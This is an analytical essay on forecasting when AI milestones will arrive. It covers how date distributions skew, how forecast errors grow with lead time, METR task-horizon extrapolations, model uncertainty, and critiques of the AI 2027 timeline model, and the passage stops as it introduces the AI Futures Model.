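# Forecasting when AI will have its effects: how accuracy falls with distance and how precisely dates can be given

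## What a forecast of a date claims

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually name the year in which a system will match human workers, most firms will use one, or employment figures will show the result. People in the field call these forecasts "AI timelines". They produce them by polling AI researchers, pooling the guesses of forecasters on websites such as Metaculus, modelling how much computing power developers will have, and extending measured trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the dates have moved earlier across these methods. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 2070, and by early 2026 they put it at about 2033. AGI is roughly a system that does most economically valuable work as well as people do,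 though Metaculus uses a less demanding definition.

People still name years that are far apart. The philosopher Toby Ord collects some of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI systems might amount to a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. They seem to disagree, but it is hard to tell by how much, because they are dating different events and may not mean the same thing by a date.

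### A value at a date, or a date for a value

Some forecasts estimate a value on a given date, such as the price of a solar panel in 2030. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) makes a forecast of this kind, giving a distribution of possible prices for solar modules. AI timelines instead estimate the date when a given level will be reached, like a forecast of when a panel will cost half as much as today. How large an error in the date results from an error in the value depends on how steep the trend is.

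The research organisation METR has measured a steep trend in AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. For each system they worked out a task horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes half the time. They found that the task horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A tenfold error in measuring it therefore equals 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, which is why METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) puts the damage to the arrival date at only around two years. Compare a country's output per hour, growing at 2% a year. There an error of 10% in the level shifts the date by almost five years. (This tolerance on steep trends covers errors in the level only.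 An error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling still to come.)

Unlike a question about a value, a question about a date may have no answer, because the event may never happen. This makes it risky to infer a date from an average path. Suppose some quantity has to rise by 100 points, and a forecaster thinks three paths equally likely: 30 points a year, 6 points a year, or no growth. The average path rises 12 points a year and gets there in 8.3 years. But the first path takes 3.3 years, the second takes 16.7 and the third never gets there, so the median arrival time is 16.7 years, twice what the average path suggests. de la Peña (2011), in *On a new approach for estimating threshold crossing times*, encountered this problem in climate projections of declining rainfall, and reported that estimators built on the separate trajectories did better in several situations than the crossing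 time of the mean path. AI forecasters also face this problem. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, notes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that running its model once with every parameter at its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many simulated runs.

### Capability, deployment, aggregate effect

A milestone is a defined event whose date someone forecasts. Sarma and colleagues sort AI milestones by stage. Capability means a system that can do the work exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Deployment means organisations use it for the work. An aggregate effect is a change in employment, output or some other society-wide figure. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, and economists tend to forecast aggregate effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist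 who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

In software, a capability milestone could be an AI agent that succeeds half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person a month. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) extended the trend in METR's measurements since 2023 and dated this milestone to around September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. The slower trend since 2019 gives November 2028. They call these dates an extrapolation, not a forecast.

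A deployment milestone for the same technology could be that half of all firms use agents to build software they would otherwise have bought. No trend line gives a date for that, and there are only scattered early signs. In a McKinsey survey from the spring of 2026 that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build the software itself with coding agents. A firm that skipped one small tool counts the same in that figure as a firm that dropped its main supplier, and nobody checked whether the home-made tools worked.

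One sign of an aggregate effect could be a 10% fall in employment at American software publishers. That employment was 652,900 in August 2026, compared with a peak of 664,300 in November 2022. Purchased packages rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The figure for in-house software may miss increases in output, because the national accounts value this software by what firms pay their developers. If the same staff build three times as much with agents, the measured value doesn't change.

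The same technology, in the same autumn, therefore looks a year from one milestone and an unknown distance from the other two. The adoption lag is the time from capability to a stated level of deployment, and estimating it requires a threshold for each. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* sets the first at AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the second at AI that does half of them. The stages don't have to come in order. Malo and colleagues suggest that software vendors may have to cut prices as soon as customers could credibly build a substitute, before any customer has built one.

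### Milestones without an exact date

Some milestones will have no exact date even after everyone agrees that they have passed. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can see it clearly and make sensible plans for it, but once inside they cannot say which step took them in. Ord thinks we have already reached the edge of the cloud. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but grants that the matter is debatable. One definition that Sarma and colleagues list measures systems against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, and its creators scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%. If historians ever try to date AGI, some may choose a year when other people still thought it was in the future.

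A milestone can include a number and still be too vague to date precisely. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can do, but "AI can do month-long software tasks" is incomplete without a success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that a system's task horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than at 50%. With a doubling time of seven months, choosing one rate over the other moves the milestone by 14 to 18 months. The date also depends on who would take a month to do the task. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, a difference equivalent to another 16 to 29 months. Equal ratios of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from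 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Unless a forecaster specifies the success rate and whose working time counts, a date range narrower than a year or two is more precise than the definition of the milestone allows.

Forecasting platforms deal with vagueness by writing rules in advance. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has AI agents write the questions and instructs them to define every relevant term and make sure that some source will settle the outcome on the closing date. Such concrete criteria cover less than the broad idea behind them. Sarma and colleagues think they are also easier to meet, which probably makes market dates earlier than survey dates. Surveys have kept the looser wording, which makes their answers harder to score. A 2016 survey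 of AI researchers asked for the year by which each of about 32 milestones had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and for the chance of each by 2026 and 2036. *Through a Glass Darkly*, in Asterisk, later compared the answers with events and found the scoring "hard and subjective".

### One belief, several dates

Even when a milestone is precisely defined, a forecaster who is unsure when it will be reached has a date distribution: a probability for each possible year, and some probability of "never". Any single year she names is a summary of that distribution, and the usual summaries can differ by a decade or more.

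The mode, median and mean of a forecast can be far apart. Suppose the waiting time has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the median be 10 years and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm be 1, so that a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by e, about 2.7. The mode is then 10 × e^(−1), or about 3.7 years, and the mean is 10 × e^(1/2), or about 16.5 years. The 80% interval runs from 10 × e^(−1.28) to 10 × e^(1.28), or from about 2.8 to 36 years.

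| Summary | Meaning | Years from now | Chance the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of 80% interval | 10% cumulative probability | 2.8 | 10% |
| Mode | the single most likely moment | 3.7 | 16% |
| Median date | as likely before as after | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | probability-weighted average | 16.5 | 69% |
| Upper end of 80% interval | 90% cumulative probability | 36 | 90% |

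In 2026, a forecaster with this belief could honestly give the date as around 2030 (the most likely year), 2036 (the median) or 2042 or 2043 (the mean). The most likely year is especially suspect because it has less than 7% of the probability here. The mean becomes infinite if the forecaster gives "never" any probability. This is one reason forecasters prefer medians and intervals.

Another way to describe the same belief is the yearly hazard, which is the chance of the event in a given year if it has not happened before that year. In the example, the hazard starts at 1% in the first year, rises to 8% by the sixth, and then falls slowly to about 5% in the thirtieth. If ten years pass and the forecaster has learned nothing except that the event did not happen, her new median is another 9.6 years away, so her date has moved back by almost a decade even though she has not changed her mind.

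Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project publishes a distribution of this shape for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Forethought reports it, the mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to somewhere past 2050. In early 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, reported that the group had pushed its date back. According to AI Futures, they had compared an old mode with the output of a new model run with median parameters. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but the newspapers' comparison could not show by how much.

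### Why the distributions lean to the right

In all these cases the late side of the distribution stretches much further than the early side. One reason is that the event cannot happen before today, while nothing limits how late it can be. The other is that a waiting time is a distance divided by a speed, so equal uncertainty about speed in both directions produces unequal uncertainty about the date. If a milestone is ten units of progress away and the forecaster expects one unit a year, give or take half a unit, the central estimate is 10 years. The fast case takes 6.7 years, which is 3.3 years earlier, and the slow case takes 20, which is 10 years later.

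Delays also add up when an event needs several things to happen first. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) models a buyer who replaces a product only after k improvements, which arrive at random at an average rate λ. The expected wait is k/λ and its standard deviation is √k/λ. If the buyer needs four improvements and they arrive 2.5 years apart on average, the wait has a mean of 10 years, a standard deviation of 5 and a mode of 7.5. In this model, which is illustrative and not fitted to data, the hazard keeps rising because more of the improvements may have arrived with each passing year. In the lognormal example, the hazard eventually falls. The natural interpretation is that the forecaster does not know the pace, so each year without the event is evidence that the pace is slow.

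The spread relative to the mean is 1/√k only if the steps are independent. In that case, a forecaster could give a much narrower interval, relative to the mean, for a milestone with a hundred small steps than for one with four. But a chip shortage or a new law would slow many of the steps together, and most of that precision would be lost.

### When an interval is too narrow

One outcome can seldom refute a date distribution, since nearly every year had some probability. Forecasters instead check many distributions together for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone's 80% intervals are well calibrated, about 80% of the events should fall inside them. Sometimes poor calibration is clear before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% intervals on AI results in 2027, including the percentage of contestants that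 the best system would beat in a programming contest. People could have answered "0 to 100", but they gave ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half can be right, whatever the result is.

Intervals from models can also be too narrow because they include only the sources of uncertainty that the modelers put in. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a task horizon of one month and got mid-2029, with an 80% interval two or three years wide (they give its upper end once as mid-2030 and once as mid-2031). The interval leaves out any future change in the trend and any gap between test tasks and real work, the two sources that they say account for most of their uncertainty.

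Very wide intervals would avoid all of these problems, but they would be useless for planning. Users of such forecasts need to know how narrow an interval can be and still be justified when the forecast is made 2, 10 or 30 years before the event.

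## How errors grow with lead time

The simplest way to forecast when a milestone will be reached is to measure how fast something has grown and assume it will keep growing at that rate. The likely error depends on the lead time, which is the time between making a forecast and the moment it is about, and on whether events that push the trend off course have temporary or lasting effects.

Suppose a silicon shortage raises solar panel prices 10% above the trend line this year. If prices return to the line when the shortage ends, the shock doesn't affect the accuracy of a forecast for ten years from now. If next year's improvement starts from the higher price, the shock is permanent and every later shock adds to it. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond assume permanent shocks in *How predictable is technological progress?*, which covers the falling costs of products from DNA sequencing to Japanese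 beer. They found that forecasts based on this assumption are also more accurate on average than those that assume a return to the trend line, especially at short lead times.

Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The drift, μ, is the underlying yearly change, and n is that year's shock, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation K. For solar modules, μ was −0.10, so they became about 10% cheaper a year. K was 0.15, so in a typical year the change differed from that rate by about 15 percentage points.

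### Two sources of error

The forecaster doesn't know μ. She estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes, and predicts that over a lead time of τ years y will move by τ times her estimate. When the year arrives, her error is

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the τ shocks since the forecast

The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τK². Her estimate of μ is an average over m shocks and has a variance of K²/m, which becomes τ²K²/m once she multiplies the estimate by τ. Shocks before the forecast have nothing to do with shocks after it, so the two parts add:

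mean squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

She has to estimate K as well, from the same m changes. A short record can look calm by luck, and errors then turn out large compared with the K she expected. If the errors are in units of her estimated K, their mean square is

(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The extra factor is 2 when m is 5, about 1.29 when m is 10, and close to 1 for long records. It is the same at every lead time. With ten years of data, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) grows like this:

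| Lead time | Typical error, compared with one year | Share of squared error from misjudging the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 9% |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 17% |
| 5 years | 2.6 | 33% |
| 10 years | 4.3 | 50% |
| 20 years | 7.4 | 67% |
| 30 years | 10.4 | 75% |

The shocks and the misjudged rate contribute equally to the error when the lead time is as long as the record. At much shorter lead times the shocks dominate, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the lead time. At much longer lead times the misjudged rate dominates, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the lead time.

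Measuring more often does little to reduce the second part. The average of m yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between cancel out. If shocks are permanent, only a longer record makes the growth rate more certain. Extra measurements do help estimate K and reduce the effect of measurement error.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested whether forecasting from a possible cause of progress, in this case production, is more accurate than extending a trend over time. An experience curve assumes that each doubling of the total number of units ever produced cuts the unit cost by a constant fraction. Across 51 products and technologies, experience curves forecast about as well as simple time trends, even though the test used actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster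 wouldn't have. For many products, total production had itself grown exponentially, so it added little information beyond the date. The method does better when past production grew unevenly, because uneven growth makes it easier to see how strongly cost responds to production. The same reasoning applies to forecasting AI ability from the computing power that goes into it. A forecaster must first predict computing power to get a date, and smooth past growth in computing power is little guide to what would happen if that growth stopped being smooth.

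### How the formula did on past prices

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hindcasts, making forecasts from the data up to some past year and comparing them with what followed. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For the other 53, they based each forecast on only five yearly changes, so that even short records would yield many forecasts. They made 6,391 forecasts in all, at lead times of up to 20 years.

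The squared errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks weren't independent, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another one. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every lead time. They chose that value to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is expected, though the same value had to fit all 20 lead times. The average of their estimates of θ for individual technologies is only about 0.25, which their tests reject as too low. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

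The carry-over of shocks from one year to the next makes a large difference to the estimated chance of unlikely outcomes. Using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If the shocks are assumed to be independent, the same formula gives about 1%.

The choice of technologies is a bigger worry for anyone borrowing these results. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive over the period. They used each technology's full record to decide, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. For several decades, as they note, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, so many people took nuclear power for an improving technology. The hindcasts therefore measure how uncertain a forecaster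 should be if she already knows that the technology will keep improving. For AI, that assumption seems mild over two years but much stronger over twenty. Also, few of the records are long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and beyond about 11 years there are signs that progress tended to be slower than the trend implied.

Experts' intervals seem to be narrower than this record justifies. Farmer and Lafond thought individual experts' ranges for the future cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with their own, though the experts were judging a somewhat different cost. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021) compared expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various earlier years, with actual costs in 2019. The ranges from trend models contained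 the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Almost all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. The long-range hindcasts tended to err the other way, so a forecaster can't correct her dates by always moving them in the same direction.

### From an error in the value to an error in the date

Farmer and Lafond also work through an example that amounts to predicting a date instead of the value on a given date. They consider when solar modules will become cheaper than a rival technology that costs a third as much in 2013 and whose price has no trend. Solar's price must fall by ln 3, or about 1.10, on a logarithmic scale, and it falls by 0.10 a year, so the central estimate is 11 years, or 2024.

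Call the distance a, the speed μ (now counted as positive) and the typical yearly shock σ. Even a forecaster who knew μ exactly would be uncertain about the date. After a/μ years, the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of σ√(a/μ). Since the trend covers μ each year, dividing by μ turns that into years, and squaring the result gives a variance of aσ²/μ³. The exact theory of when a continuous random walk first reaches a level, known as the first-passage time, gives the same two results:

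mean wait = a/μ  
variance of the wait = aσ²/μ³

With a = 1.10, μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.15, the wait has a mean of 11 years and a standard deviation of about 5. A milestone four times as far away would have a standard deviation only twice as large, so if shocks were the only source of error, distant dates would be more precise than near ones relative to the length of the wait.

Uncertainty about the rate of improvement, μ, removes that advantage. The wait is a/μ, so a given percentage error in μ produces roughly the same percentage error in the wait, however long the wait is. With 33 yearly changes, the standard error of solar's rate is 0.15/√33, or 0.026. If the true rate is one standard error faster than the estimate, the wait is 8.7 years, which is 2.3 years shorter than forecast. If it is one standard error slower, the wait is 14.9 years, which is 3.9 years longer. For a milestone ten times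 as far away, these waits and errors in years would all be ten times as large.

With the shocks, their carry-over and the uncertain rate all included, and the rival's price held constant, the formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after about 5 years, a 50% chance after 11 and a 90% chance only after about 32. The range is this wide even though solar has one of the best-documented price trends in the world and the median lead time is barely more than a decade.

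Errors in the date are small for a steep trend only if its shocks are no larger than a slow trend's, but among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. On the logarithmic scale, DNA sequencing improved by 0.84 a year, more than eight times as fast as solar modules, but its typical yearly shock was 0.83. A typical shock therefore moved the date by about one year for DNA sequencing, one and a half years for solar modules and half a year for transistors.

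### METR's task horizon as a worked case

The trend that AI forecasters most often extend in this way is METR's task horizon. Its January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, gives a doubling time of 89 days when measured from 2024, 131 days from 2023 and 196 days from 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a task horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then.

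Starting from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, the waits are:

| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling time 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 3.3 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |

Software tasks illustrate how the error grows. The dates forecast from the three doubling times differ by one year for work-month tasks, two years for work-year tasks and four years for tasks of 100 work-years. The gap grows in step with the number of doublings.

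An error in the starting point, by contrast, shifts every date in the table by the same amount. METR's interval for the 16-hour figure runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings, which take almost exactly one year at a doubling time of 131 days. Uncertainty about the starting point therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about speed for the work-month, but speed matters about four times as much for 100 work-years. The best and worst combinations of starting point and speed give a range of 0.4 to 2.3 years for the work-month and 2.9 to 7.8 years for 100 work-years.

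The starting point is uncertain because few of METR's tasks are long enough to be hard for the newest models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often has to guess the human time for long tasks instead of measuring it. In January 2026 she had predicted that the leading task horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40. By early March METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and she thought her forecast was much too low. Stretched to 95% on a logarithmic scale, her interval for a model almost a year away is about as wide as METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which already existed.

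The third source of error is the choice of threshold. Nobody knows how long a task an AI system would have to be able to complete before it could, for example, run a research project without help, though several models of AI timelines depend on this figure. Moving the threshold from one work-year to 100 work-years adds 6.6 doublings, or 2.4 years at the middle speed. The longest thresholds are also hard to interpret. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people couldn't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. A task of 100 work-years would have to be a single connected project, and METR couldn't practically time a contractor doing one.

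METR's first extrapolation shows how quickly such dates can move. It started from a task horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and reached a work-month in mid-2029. By May 2026 that trend implied a horizon of about 4 hours, but METR measured at least 16. From this new starting point, even the slowest doubling time in the table gives early 2028. The middle one gives mid-2027, close to the September 2027 that Malo and colleagues got from the trend since 2023. So in 14 months the date for the same milestone moved earlier by more than a year, and perhaps by two.

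### Which growth rate to use

Most of the spread in the table comes from the choice of period. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. A forecaster who believes something changed in 2024 has a good reason to use only the recent data. But if shocks are permanent, a two-year record leaves the growth rate nearly twice as uncertain as a seven-year record, however many models METR tested in those two years. I don't think any formula settles how to weigh the recent rate's greater relevance against its greater uncertainty.

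Part of the measured speed may also come from the tasks used to measure it. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks runs from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time, and the leading models crossed it between about 2023 and early 2025. Their task horizons could grow quickly over that stretch without much gain in ability, so a doubling time that includes those years may be shorter than future doubling times.

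On 20 November 2026, METR published an update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The waits in the table are for work that a computer can check.

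Figures from inside a company suggest how much difference that makes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to those rates implies that the agents succeeded half the time at tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. The doubling time is about five months, not far from METR's, but the October task length is about a seventh of 16 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that gap equals about a year of progress.

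At 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. The calculation is rough because it uses four rounded percentages and the 80% lengths are far shorter than the tasks in the data. But Ramez Naam also reports, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predict. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks. If Naam is right about real work, the task horizon at a stricter success rate is not only shorter but also grows more slowly, so a forecaster can't allow for the stricter rate by adding a fixed number of months.

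### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but real trends sometimes break. The cost of building coal plants, for example, fell for a long time and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks, but their hindcasts included periods when breaks occurred, so the errors they measured reflect them. They concluded from pooled data on 53 technologies that breaks were neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. METR's record is a single seven-year series, so it can't show how often trends of its kind break.

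Errors grow faster than the formula allows if the growth rate takes a small random step up or down each year. The squared error from this source grows with the cube of the lead time, so the typical error at 20 years is about 32 times the error at 2 years, compared with 10 times if the rate is constant but misjudged.

A single break in the trend also affects distant forecasts much more than near ones. With a constant 131-day doubling time, the work-month arrives after 1.2 years and the 100 work-years after 4.9. If the pace doubles after the first year, those waits become 1.1 and 2.9 years, and if it halves, they become 1.4 and 8.8. The possibility of a break can almost be ignored when forecasting the work-month, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation when forecasting the 100 work-years.

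There is some evidence that a break has already happened. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that figure very uncertain. It also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

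In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up the development of better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The distinction matters for dates because a one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a doubled pace halves every remaining wait, which takes a few months off a near milestone and years off a distant one.

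Others expect the trend to slow instead. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes some of the recent speed to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget, so the post expects a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. Past data are little help in predicting when such a slowdown would come. METR declines to fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and small differences in the data would lead to very different ceilings.

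In its work at Anthropic, METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the following 12 months. METR changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the conclusion, according to Infobae. At a doubling time of 131 days, 12 months is enough for 2.8 of the 13.6 doublings needed to get from 16 hours to 100 work-years.

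## Why models of the same trends give different years

Two forecasters can start from the same METR measurements, agree on the doubling time and still name dates years apart because they use different models. Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for longer. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, took temperature predictions from 15 climate models under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and divided the uncertainty into three parts. Natural variability is the run of warmer and colder years that would occur even if emissions had no effect. Model uncertainty is the spread among the 15 models' predictions for the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how much people will emit.

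In climate projections, the main source of uncertainty changes with lead time. For the next decade, natural variability accounts for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models dominate almost everywhere, and by the ninth, the choice of emissions scenario matters most over much of the globe. That choice makes very little difference for about the first 30 years because the climate responds slowly.

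The uncertainty in AI forecasts has the same three parts as in climate forecasts. Shocks that push a trend off course correspond to natural variability. Model spread is the difference between the dates that models give for the same milestone. Scenario uncertainty includes whether companies and governments decide to slow down or speed up AI development. But each part's share of the uncertainty in climate forecasts doesn't carry over to AI. A company that stops a training run immediately delays its next model, so human choices can matter even to a forecast for next year.

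### Adding up the uncertainty

The law of total variance gives the uncertainty of a forecaster who doesn't know which model is right. For a waiting time T,

variance of T = average of the variances within the models + variance of the models' means

Suppose three equally credible models give mean waits of 3, 8 and 20 years, with standard deviations of 2, 5 and 12 years. The average variance within the models is (4 + 25 + 144)/3, or 57.7. The average of the three means is 10.3 years, and the variance of the means around it is 50.9. The total variance is 108.6, so the combined standard deviation is about 10.4 years. Differences between the models' means account for 47% of the total variance.

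A forecaster who picks the middle model and reports its standard deviation of 5 years therefore understates her uncertainty by half. Better data within each model could reduce the combined standard deviation only to 7.1 years, because the models' dates would still differ even if each model gave an exact one. Only evidence about which model is right could reduce it further.

This calculation, like any that uses means, fails if a model assigns some probability to the milestone never happening, but averaging the models' probabilities still works. If the three models give the milestone an 80%, 30% and 5% chance of happening within five years, the average is 38%.

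### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a model estimating how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, and when a developer could afford that much. The inputs were trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. She converted better algorithms into "effective compute", the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Her median date was 2050 for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

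The model gives different dates because nobody knows which biological process is the right comparison. Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs during one human childhood, around 10^24 operations. Her highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans, around 10^41. Closing that gap, a factor of 10^17, takes 17 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year and about 36 if it grows threefold. Cotra spread her probability over six anchors, so most of the spread in her dates came from this question.

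*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar in mind, centred on AI that could automate research. Some of the shift would therefore have happened even if AI had progressed exactly as she expected.

Later models kept the brain comparison and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. One of them, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, originally put AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with updated data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, around a decade earlier.

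### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland says on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They supported this timing with a model of when the "superhuman coder", an AI that would greatly outperform a leading company's programmers, would arrive. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's task horizon until it reached the length required for that milestone.

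The model allowed for ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D

If D is 5 months, the task horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, criticizes this assumption mainly because it makes the curve shoot up within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today. If the target is 15 doublings away and D is 5 months, the wait is 40 months. If today's systems are actually about 33,000 times worse, the target is 30 doublings away, but the wait is still only 48 months. With exponential growth, the same error in the starting point would add more than six years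 rather than eight months. titotal also argues that the model's curves fit METR's past measurements poorly when run backwards, and that many other curves could fit the available data.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found some real mistakes, said they would mostly fix them, and paid a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their case for the faster curve, which the AI Futures Project repeated in December 2025, is that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite task horizon, so the trend has to bend upwards eventually.

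I find titotal more persuasive on the date. The argument from infinity is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't determine when the bend starts or how sharp it is. The 10% figure was a guess, and much of the result depended on it. Lifland seems to have distrusted the result too. The model gave him December 2028, but his own median was 2030, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

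### How the same group added five years, then removed some

The replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, forecasts the arrival of a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder (AC). An AC is an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. In later updates, the group describes this milestone as the point when the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

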